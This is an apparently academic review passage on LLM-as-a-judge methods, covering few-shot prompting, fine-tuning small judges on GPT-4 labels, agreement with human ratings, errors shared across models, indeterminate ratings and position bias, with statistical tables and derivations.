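Studies that varied the number of examples in the judge's prompt disagree about their value. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a judge's agreement with known scores, measured by Pearson correlation and kappa, rose when the prompt included examples, and eight examples worked best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found almost no effect on pairwise comparison. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own replies over those of Qwen2.5-7B in 54.0% of cases without examples and 53.2% with them. The largest change across six such match-ups was four percentage points. Individual verdicts may have changed more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate.

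Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies, such as whether a reply could lead to harm. Prompts with more guidance, including examples of how to judge, helped most models with at least 32 billion parameters. Most smaller models, though not Qwen2.5-14B, did as well or better with a simple prompt, perhaps because they have trouble combining long instructions.

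Examples may help most when the judge has a scale to learn, which would reconcile these findings. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 has to learn what separates a 3 from a 4, while a judge that picks the better of two replies doesn't. The studies also used different models and prompts, so this is only a guess. A direct test would give the same small judge the same replies, vary only the number of examples, and report both the correlation with the reference scores and the average difference from them. If examples mainly teach the scale, adding more should reduce the difference but barely change the correlation.

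### Training on a strong judge's verdicts

Fine-tuning raised every model's correlation with GPT-4's scores, by between 0.19 and 0.30. The researchers trained each small model on about 86,000 of GPT-4's verdicts, with three passes through the data. Even Qwen1.5-0.5B, at 0.36 after fine-tuning, had a higher correlation than every model that was only prompted. Phi-3-mini improved most, from 0.30 to 0.59. The results table lists these as Spearman correlations (0.2965 and 0.5938) and gives Pearson correlations of 0.33 and 0.63, but the paper's text calls both figures Pearson correlations and gives the starting value as 0.2844. The researchers did only one training run per model, so the results don't show how much the correlations would vary between runs.

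Some of the gain from training may have come from learning the criteria rather than from better judgment. The small models' prompt left out the list of fault types that GPT-4 was given, so they had to infer what counted as a fault from the training verdicts. Giving the untrained models GPT-4's full prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the missing list.

Fine-tuning also made the models' comments more similar in wording to GPT-4's. Llama-3-8B's overlap with GPT-4, measured by BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 10 to 40. Phi-3-mini reached only 36, but 49% of its comments on faulty replies were valid, compared with 40% for Llama-3-8B, so similar wording does not guarantee that a comment identifies the right fault.

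Mendonça and colleagues tested whether the training carried over by running three of the models on two older sets of dialogues with human-rated replies, FED and DSTC10. Most of the replies came from chatbots that were outdated by 2024. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The untuned models had no examples in their prompts this time.

| Judge | FED, prompt only | FED, fine-tuned | DSTC10, prompt only | DSTC10, fine-tuned |
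|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | Not tested | 0.33 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.59 | Not tested | 0.41 | Not tested |

The gains are much smaller than on *SODA-EVAL*. On FED, Llama-3-8B got worse and Phi-3-mini's Pearson correlation fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51. FED has only about 370 rated replies, so changes of this size could be noise. Mendonça and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the older chatbots and partly to rating guidelines focused on fluency and relevance.

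The models also had less room to improve. They had learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, so even a perfect imitation would score no higher than GPT-4 Turbo's own 0.59 and 0.41 on these sets. Training closed about a third of the gap between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4 Turbo on both sets. The gap was modest even before training, with an untuned Llama-3-8B only 0.08 behind GPT-4 Turbo on FED. This suggests that small judges come much closer to strong ones when the faults are easy to spot.

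GPT-4's labels have stayed in use longer than the first models meant to match them. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists *SODA-EVAL* among the test data for DSTC12, a later edition of the competition that produced DSTC10.

### How far the training carries over

According to Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuned judges can do well in particular settings but aren't general substitutes for a strong model like GPT-4. The weak results of JudgeLM and most other fine-tuned judges on JudgeBench, also from 2024, are consistent with this view.

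Prometheus 2 is a harder test because its developers designed it to be flexible. It accepts the user's own criteria and can score one reply or compare two. Biskupski and Kleber compared the 7-billion-parameter version with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, on 534 items covering eight kinds of yes-or-no question. Prometheus 2 did worse on every kind except detecting personal information. It also gave unexpected results with any prompt other than its developers' own, so Biskupski and Kleber had to use that one.

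Biskupski and Kleber point out that Prometheus 2 had no training on yes-or-no verdicts and may depend on reference answers that their test didn't always include. Qwen2.5-7B is also the newer model, so its advantage could come from better general training. Still, a developer who needs to judge by new criteria will probably have the same problems with verdict format and missing references.

They also tested four models that companies had trained to filter unsafe text. On average, all four did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, and the two versions of ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. But IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5-7B in four of the six categories it was meant for. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that fine-tuned judges work best on tasks close to their training. It also supports using narrow judges that don't need to be general, such as the single-criterion add-ons in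 *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

The objection applies to some fine-tuned judges more than others. One from Skywork roughly matched GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which suggests that better training can widen the range of tasks a judge handles well. Subramanian's decision models also did well on several kinds of task when they had a reference answer.

A fine-tuned judge can also become outdated as chatbots change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) considers separately whether a judge trained on today's replies works on replies from future models, on replies from older models, and on questions it hasn't seen. The tests on FED and DSTC10 covered only older replies, while developers usually need to judge newer ones. The study found that continual learning, which updates a judge as new replies arrive, balanced old and new replies better than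 training on only stronger or only weaker replies. But continual learning requires a supply of fresh verdicts, which takes away part of the saving.

### Newer small models

*SLMJury* tested 16 small models that had no special training for grading, most of them newer than those in *SODA-EVAL*. In its main test, the judge receives a question, the right answer and another model's solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the labels 89.6% of the time, and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, agreed 88.2% of the time.

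These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. On the word problems in GSM8K, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that called every solution correct would score 89%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also scored 89% when it gave one-word verdicts. The best judges reached nearly 99%, so they were identifying incorrect solutions.

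A small model can still misjudge responses when the prompt includes the right answer. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 96% on math questions but 59% on general ones, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story. When allowed to reason, it scored 80% on the general questions.

The strongest small judges may be better than their overall scores suggest. When allowed to reason, six judges from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families scored between 79% and 80% on HellaSwag, a set of questions about what happens next, and 87% to 88% on two sets of science questions. None of the 16 judges scored above 80% on HellaSwag. *SLMJury* attributes this ceiling to the common sense HellaSwag requires, but a likelier cause is that the labeling program misreads some of the solutions, which the paper acknowledges can happen in a small fraction of cases. The judges are given the right answer, and different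 models are unlikely to fail at almost exactly the same rate.

Faulty labels would also explain why combining judges hardly helped. The best panel of three scored 89.61% by majority vote, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The paper attributes this to the best judges sharing most of their mistakes, but they would also appear to share them if many of those mistakes were really errors in the labels. Letting judges debate lowered the score. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after a debate, while a single copy allowed to reason scored 87.8%. In some debates, a confident but wrong judge persuaded one that had been right.

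A second test in *SLMJury* is closer to *SODA-EVAL*. The small judges scored answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and *SLMJury* compared their scores with those of two large models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B. The small and large models all used the same prompt, so differences in instructions can't explain the gaps this time. A third test compared the small judges' scores for summaries with human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations for the second and third tests.

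| Judge | Parameters | MT-Bench, with large models | Summaries, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Phi-4 had the highest correlation with human ratings on summaries but came ninth of 16 on MT-Bench. Phi-4-Reasoning, which is Phi-4 with added training in long reasoning, did far better on MT-Bench. *SLMJury* concludes that reasoning helps in judging the overall quality of a conversation. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the random error is around 0.1. This is too large to rank the top four judges, but Phi-4 is clearly behind the best of them.

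The small reasoning models' advantage over Phi-4 may partly reflect their similarity to the large judges rather than better judgment. The advantage disappeared on the test that used human ratings, although the tests also differed in task, with one using summaries and the other conversations. The large judges weren't necessarily good references. In Tang and colleagues' test of planted conversational flaws, gpt-oss-120b came second from last among 21 judges.

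Reasoning training doesn't help every small model. Phi-4-mini-Reasoning scored 83% when checking solutions against the right answer, while the ordinary Phi-4-mini scored 88% with the same output length limit.

Biskupski and Kleber's results roughly indicate how large a judge must be for simple verdicts. They first dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the requested output format, which removed nearly all those with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. They then required an F1 score of at least 0.85 from small models and more than 0.90 from larger ones. Among models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5-7B passed. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and several models with at least 32 billion parameters came close. One person labeled all the items. Many involved plainly harmful content, which made the task easier than finding a contradiction in a polite conversation.

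The explanations from the small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, were weaker than its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber rated 80% to 86% of them as high quality, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's explanations didn't match its verdict, and others were too general to show that it had understood the task.

A lightweight judge can miss serious faults even in routine checks. Mendonça and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively light model, to check each message from the simulated user as they generated the dialogues for *MEDAL*. GPT-4.1 later found malformed user messages in 6.4% of the dialogues. In most of these, the simulated user had taken on the chatbot's role. *MEDAL* didn't test small models as judges of the finished dialogues, so it can't show whether they have caught up since *SODA-EVAL*.

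### Small judges and human ratings

A small judge that agrees with a large one is useful only to the extent that the large one is right, so some researchers compare small judges directly with people. In September 2026, Tiwari did this for Llama-3-8B, one of the models from *SODA-EVAL*, and Qwen2.5-7B. Nine people scored 300 replies from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every reply three times with the same instructions.

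| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Spearman correlation with the average human score | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average judge score minus average human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Replies with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

Both judges were far too generous. The two error figures in the table average over scores that were too high and scores that were too low, and together they are enough to work out how much of the error came from each. Scores that were too high accounted for about 92% of Llama-3-8B's total error and 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each score would remove some of that error.

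Qwen2.5-7B's errors were clearly smaller than Llama-3-8B's, but its higher correlation could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from 0.15 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Repeating the same score is weak evidence that a judge is good. Llama-3-8B was the more consistent of the two judges but the less accurate. Consistency under an identical prompt depends largely on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Tiwari doesn't give the judges' temperature. Biskupski and Kleber set it to zero, and their 12 best judges gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time over five runs. The small Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o.

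The human raters agreed unusually closely (the average correlation between pairs was 0.97), so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. The judges' correlations varied widely by type of question. They were highest on factual questions (0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B) and below 0.16 for both judges on reasoning and writing. On math, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.51 and Llama-3-8B only 0.03. Each category has 60 replies, so correlations below about 0.25 are hard to distinguish from zero.

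The replies came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, far weaker than any chatbot now in use, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. The generous scores suggest that the two judges often failed to recognize even such replies as poor. The results are weak evidence of how small judges would grade a modern chatbot, whose faults are less obvious. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models of the same size may do better. Subramanian's results for Qwen3.5-4B, which matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on JudgeBench, suggest that they do better, at least on questions with a right answer.

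Llama-3-8B's Spearman correlation with human judgments was 0.50 on FED but only 0.26 on Tiwari's replies, so a developer who had seen only the FED result would expect much closer agreement on the second set.

The two judges' scores in Tiwari's study correlated more strongly with each other (Pearson correlation of 0.53) than with the average human score (0.28 and 0.34). Both models gave high scores to some of the same replies that people rated poorly, so a second small judge that confirms the first adds less assurance than a second person would.

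## What the reference labels can establish

When a strong model supplies the reference labels, a smaller judge model scores higher when it repeats the strong model's mistakes, such as GPT-4's false alarm about the catalytic converter. A high correlation with GPT-4 shows that a judge can replace GPT-4, but someone has to check GPT-4's labels to establish whether either model is right.

### How people checked GPT-4

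Mendonça and colleagues had volunteers from their own lab check two samples of GPT-4's verdicts for *SODA-EVAL*. For the first sample, three people read each of 200 replies and marked GPT-4's list of its faults as right, partly right or wrong. On average they accepted 86% of the verdicts, including verdicts that a reply had no faults. The strictest annotator accepted 77% and the most lenient 91%.

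The average kappa between annotators was only 0.36, partly because they accepted most of GPT-4's verdicts. If the answers were a simple yes or no and each annotator accepted 86%, two annotators would agree on 76% of verdicts by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 would mean they agreed on about 85%. But they often disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. Under the same assumptions, when one annotator rejected a verdict, another would also reject it only 45% of the time.

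The table shows how often at least two of the three annotators accepted GPT-4's verdict.

| GPT-4's verdict | Share of the sample | Accepted by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 30.5% | 92% |
| Coherence | 21.5% | 77% |
| Repetition | 9% | 61% |
| Common sense | 8% | 73% |
| Fluency, narration, antisocial content | 1.5% to 2.5% each | 100% |

The low figure for repetition may be partly due to a mistake in the instructions. The published version defines repetition as inferring information that isn't in the dialogue, and fluency as repeating earlier information. The definitions appear to have been shifted down by one line.

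The annotators didn't check the labels for engagement faults, because the researchers considered these faults subjective. Engagement faults are the second most common kind in the full dataset, and the small judges missed nearly all of them, so part of those judges' poor results depends on labels the annotators didn't check.

The check is also weak on faults that GPT-4 missed, because an annotator who reads that a reply has no faults may search it less carefully than one who starts without a verdict. Even so, the majority found a fault in five of the 61 replies that GPT-4 had passed. At that rate, GPT-4 would have missed faults in about 7,500 of the 91,500 replies it passed across the whole dataset, although five replies are too few for a reliable estimate.

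For the second check, five people scored 100 replies from 1 to 5 without seeing anything from GPT-4. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the average human score (95% confidence interval roughly 0.62 to 0.81). The annotators' own scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with that average, so GPT-4 matched the group about as well as its members did. GPT-4 may even have done better if each annotator's own score counted toward the average, which the paper doesn't specify. In that case, a typical annotator's correlation with the average of the other four would be only about 0.58.

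The annotators then saw GPT-4's list of faults for each reply, but not its score, and could revise their own scores. GPT-4's correlation with the average rose to 0.82, and the annotators' rose to 0.86.

Mendonça and colleagues think the list helped people notice faults they had overlooked. The scores moved closest to GPT-4's on replies with coherence faults, which take the most effort to find. The instructions also allowed annotators to disagree with the list.

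But the list may also have drawn the annotators toward GPT-4's opinion. They revised their scores only for replies in which GPT-4 had reported a fault, and most revisions lowered the score. GPT-4 had written the same list just before choosing its own score, so anyone who accepted the list had a reason to give a similar score. The annotators' agreement with one another would rise under either explanation, since they all saw the same list. Two of the five moved much closer to GPT-4's scores and another hardly moved, perhaps because they differed in how carefully they had read the replies or in how readily they deferred to the model.

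Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by adding invented faults to some of the lists. If annotators lowered their scores for those faults too, the lists would be influencing their judgment. Without such a test, 0.73 is the better estimate of how well GPT-4 matches people who judge for themselves.

### Why agreement doesn't carry over

Suppose a small judge agrees with GPT-4 on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, and GPT-4 agrees with people on 80%. If the small judge differs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 disagrees with people, it agrees with people on 90% of the verdicts. If it differs only where GPT-4 and people agree, it agrees with people on 70%. The first two figures alone aren't enough to tell which case holds.

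The range is much wider for correlations. Let a be the small judge's correlation with GPT-4, b GPT-4's correlation with people, and c the small judge's correlation with people. After rescaling all three sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the small judge's scores and people's scores can each be split into a part that follows GPT-4 and a remainder:

small judge = a × GPT-4 + √(1 − a²) × u

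people = b × GPT-4 + √(1 − b²) × v

The remainders u and v have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with GPT-4's scores. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all the replies gives

c = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation between u and v)

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, so c lies within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The best small judge in *SODA-EVAL*, the fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, had a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4. If GPT-4's correlation of 0.73 with people held on the same replies, Phi-3-mini's correlation with people could be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.98. (The two figures actually come from different samples, so this is only an illustration.)

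The correlation would be 0.43, the middle of the range, if the small judge departs from GPT-4 at random. The extremes are unlikely, but the two figures don't rule out 0.2 or 0.7. With b at 0.73, a would have to be above 0.68 to guarantee a positive correlation with people, and about 0.96 to guarantee one of 0.5.

A developer who wants to know how well a judge agrees with people therefore has to compare the two directly. Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CASTLE* for replies to students, rated on how safe each reply was for the particular student. Ten experts scored each of 4,000 items. On the overall safety score, the correlation with the experts was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two models' scores gave a correlation of 0.79, lower than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone.

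Their paper reports these figures alongside an agreement of 0.87 among the experts, but the 0.87 is an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistent a group of raters is. It can describe the reliability of either a single rater or the average of all ten, and the average is much more reliable. So the small gap between 0.83 and 0.87 doesn't show that the model is nearly as good as an expert.

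### Mistakes that models share

If models made mistakes independently, two of them would seldom make the same one, so a verdict they agreed on would probably be right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' mistakes are independent. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

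They also used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for grading the others. This gave too much credit to models weaker than the judge and too little to stronger ones. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker chatbot answers 60. Both are right on 57 questions and both are wrong on 17. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 of those 17, the chatbot gets credit for 67 answers instead of 60. A stronger chatbot that answers 90 correctly loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. If both are right on 78 questions and give the same wrong answer on 5, the stronger chatbot gets credit for only 83. The measured gap between the two chatbots is then 16 points, when the real gap is 30.

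Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges read full written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which compares their observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models therefore don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Both the observed and the expected agreement are calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each option.

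Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even when the analysis controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. The effect therefore extends beyond a judge's preference for its own text. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks, since they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

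They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a stronger reference judge will make fewer mistakes, but other models will be more likely to share the ones that remain. *SODA-EVAL* could already have this problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues and GPT-4, from the same company, graded them.

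Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many judges with the same φ joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

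The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on those they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" are defensible minority views. But how much people disagreed on each item explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

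Models also share mistakes on questions with known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Judges can also agree closely on averages while agreeing much less on single replies. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) used Gemini and DeepSeek to score chatbots' answers about public services in 166 countries. On answers that both judges scored, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.48, but their rankings of the countries had a correlation of 0.96. Averaging over many answers reduces random differences between judges but keeps any mistake that both make. The study had no reference answers that could reveal such mistakes. The judges scored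 whether an answer cited official sources, not whether it was accurate, and Jordan and colleagues warn that judges may have the same blind spots as the models they grade.

### Faults that a model found first

Faults are rare in good chatbots' replies, so researchers often use a model to find enough of them for a benchmark. The benchmark is then less likely to include faults that this model misses, even if people label everything in it. Suppose there are 100 faulty dialogues and the first model finds 60 of them. A second judge finds 50, of which 42 are among those 60. If the benchmark contains only those 60, the second judge's measured recall is 70% rather than its true 50%, and the first model's is 100% rather than 60%.

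Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge this bias in *MEDAL*. They used GPT-4.1's labels to balance the kinds of fault in their 600 dialogues, so faults GPT-4.1 could detect are overrepresented. If those are the easiest faults to detect, the benchmark makes judges look better than they are. The bias is weaker than in the example above, because human annotators could also mark faults that GPT-4.1 had missed in the chosen dialogues. But if GPT-4.1 missed a dialogue's only fault, that dialogue could be chosen for the benchmark only as an apparently sound one.

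One reason given for choosing GPT-4.1 is that it had the highest overall recall of the judges tested. This is weak support, because a benchmark selected with GPT-4.1's labels would favor GPT-4.1 on recall.

Selection can also make a benchmark unusually hard for a particular model. This may have happened when Claude judged the JudgeBench pairs built from its own answers. In both cases, a judge's rank depends partly on which model was used to select the test items.

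### Replies with more than one defensible rating

A person rating a chatbot's reply may find two scores reasonable, such as a 2 and a 3. If the form allows only one score, it won't record that the other was also acceptable. Still, people who use these labels usually assume that each reply has one correct rating and that anyone who chose another made a mistake.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of judge. Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to whether a reply is toxic, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. They may all think theirs is the only reasonable answer, or 30 of the 60 may also consider yes reasonable, so 70 people would accept that the reply is toxic. A content filter that removes anything most people consider it reasonable to call toxic should keep the reply in the first case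 and remove it in the second. The split is 40–60 in both cases, and the researchers prove that no analysis of such forced choices can distinguish them unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

Judges also differ in how they resolve these cases. On a task about the fluency of summaries, a judge that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge. A judge may therefore disagree with people's forced choices even though it would accept the same answers they would, or match their choices while accepting quite different answers.

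The researchers compared eight judges on 11 rating tasks. In their main example, about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the judges' forced choices were compared with people's. When the measure was based on all the answers that raters would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

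These results depend on a simulation because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The experiments show that the standard method can pick a poor judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

They mainly recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. Alternatively, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. For existing data, collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. This works for yes-or-no questions and short scales, but not for scores from 1 to 100.

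### Comparing the references

Every kind of reference can be wrong in its own way.

| Reference | Basis for the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | A model's verdict | Other models may share its mistakes |
| Human labels | The opinion of one or more people | People miss faults and disagree |
| Known answers | A fact, a proof or a program's tests | Most conversational replies don't have one |
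| Planted flaws | A change that researchers made | The flaws may not resemble natural ones |

Human labels are the best reference for what people think of a reply, but even trained annotators disagree. In *MEDAL*, they agreed on over 89% of the labels on average, though many of those labels were for faults that rarely occurred. The researchers later interviewed several annotators and found that the disagreements came from personal opinion rather than carelessness. A majority vote hides these disagreements, because a 51 to 49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. If researchers publish the individual ratings, others can see whether a judge errs mostly on contested replies or on clear ones.

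The labels also depend on who the annotators were. The volunteers for *SODA-EVAL* were mostly fluent but non-native English speakers and had similar educational backgrounds. They had also used language models more than most people, which Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. Other users might have judged the same replies differently, especially on engagement or empathy.

Labels based on known answers don't depend on taste, but they usually cover only the final result. A chatbot can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning would be marked wrong. The program that compares answers can also misread a reply, which probably limited the best judges' scores in *SLMJury*. Known answers can't show whether a judge would notice that a chatbot had ignored the user's feelings.

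Researchers who plant flaws know what is wrong and where, so they can measure recall without relying on anyone's opinion of the finished reply. But the wording of the flaws may contain clues, as Xu and Gao found with agent logs. People may also disagree about whether a planted flaw is really a flaw, as with the doubtful missed clarifications in *RankJudge*.

False alarms are harder to measure with planted flaws, because a judge that flags a turn researchers did not alter may have found a natural fault that nobody knew about. Human reviewers can settle this by checking the judge's flags on ordinary replies. They should first label the replies without seeing the flags. Researchers can then mix in a few invented flags to find out how readily the reviewers accept any flag they are shown.

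## What changes a verdict when the reply stays the same

An LLM judge can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reply. It may choose differently when two replies appear in the opposite order, when it runs again, or when the developer rewords the prompt. Text inside a reply can also sway a judge without making the reply better. Researchers can detect some of these influences without reference labels, because if nothing relevant has changed, two conflicting verdicts can't both be right.

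### The order of the replies

Position bias may come from how language models process long inputs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier research that found models use information at the beginning and end of an input better than information in the middle, and that they attend more to earlier text.

To measure the effect of order, researchers run each pair in both orders, as JudgeBench does. Suppose the judge never declares a tie. If F is the share of pairs in which it picks the first reply both times, and S is the share in which it picks the second reply both times, then

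flip rate = F + S

position bias = |F − S| / 2

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner depends on the order of the replies. Position bias is the difference between the first position's share of wins and one half. A judge that picks whichever reply comes first in 10% of pairs, and whichever comes second in another 10%, has a flip rate of 20% but no position bias, because the two kinds of flips cancel out.

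A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be useless. For example, a judge that always picks the first reply would be right on 80 of 100 pairs in a benchmark that puts the better reply first in 80 of them.

| | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same verdict when run again | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the better reply | 80% | 20% |

The judge looks accurate when the replies are in their original order, but their content has no effect on its verdicts. Swapping the replies reveals this, with a flip rate of 100% and a position bias of 0.5, the highest possible value.

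Norman and colleagues measured both properties on MT-Bench. They ran each comparison three to five times at temperature 0 and calculated test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha between the runs, where 1 means the verdicts were the same in every run.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
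| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but had the largest position bias. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen when the replies were swapped, but its position bias was a tenth as large. Its changes went in both directions, and some were probably random, since it was the least repeatable judge.

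The published bias figures don't quite fit their definition. Position bias can't exceed half the flip rate under the formulas above, but the two figures are almost equal for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study may have reported F − S without halving it, though ties could also contribute to the mismatch. If the figures weren't halved, Qwen 3 8B's favored position wins about 60% of the time rather than 69%, and nearly all of its flips favor that position. The ranking of the judges would stay the same.

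Order usually matters more when the right verdict is harder to find. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, with slightly lower flip rates on JudgeBench.

A low position bias on one task doesn't guarantee a low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever was shown second both times in 794 cases and whichever was shown first both times in one case. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 5% of MT-Bench pairs, but on 24% of the pairs of summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of those pairs, about as often as a judge choosing at random would. Summaries of the same text can be very similar, and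 that paper didn't allow ties, so the judge had to pick one anyway.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the verdicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, use these rules:

- If both runs give the same verdict, keep it.
- If one run names a winner and the other declares a tie, accept the winner.
- If the runs name different winners, call it a tie.

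A judge that also reports how much better one reply is allows a finer calculation. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes the verdicts from +2 (the first reply is much better) to −2 (the second is much better), and splits them into a preference q for reply A and a bias b toward the first position:

v₁ = q + b, when A comes first

v₂ = −q + b, when A comes second

Therefore q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2. If the judge rates the first reply much better when A comes first and slightly better when B comes first, then v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1, so q = 0.5 and b = 1.5. These values indicate a slight preference for A and a strong bias toward the first position. This pair would be a tie under Chen and colleagues' rules. The calculation assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal and is less accurate near the ends of the scale.

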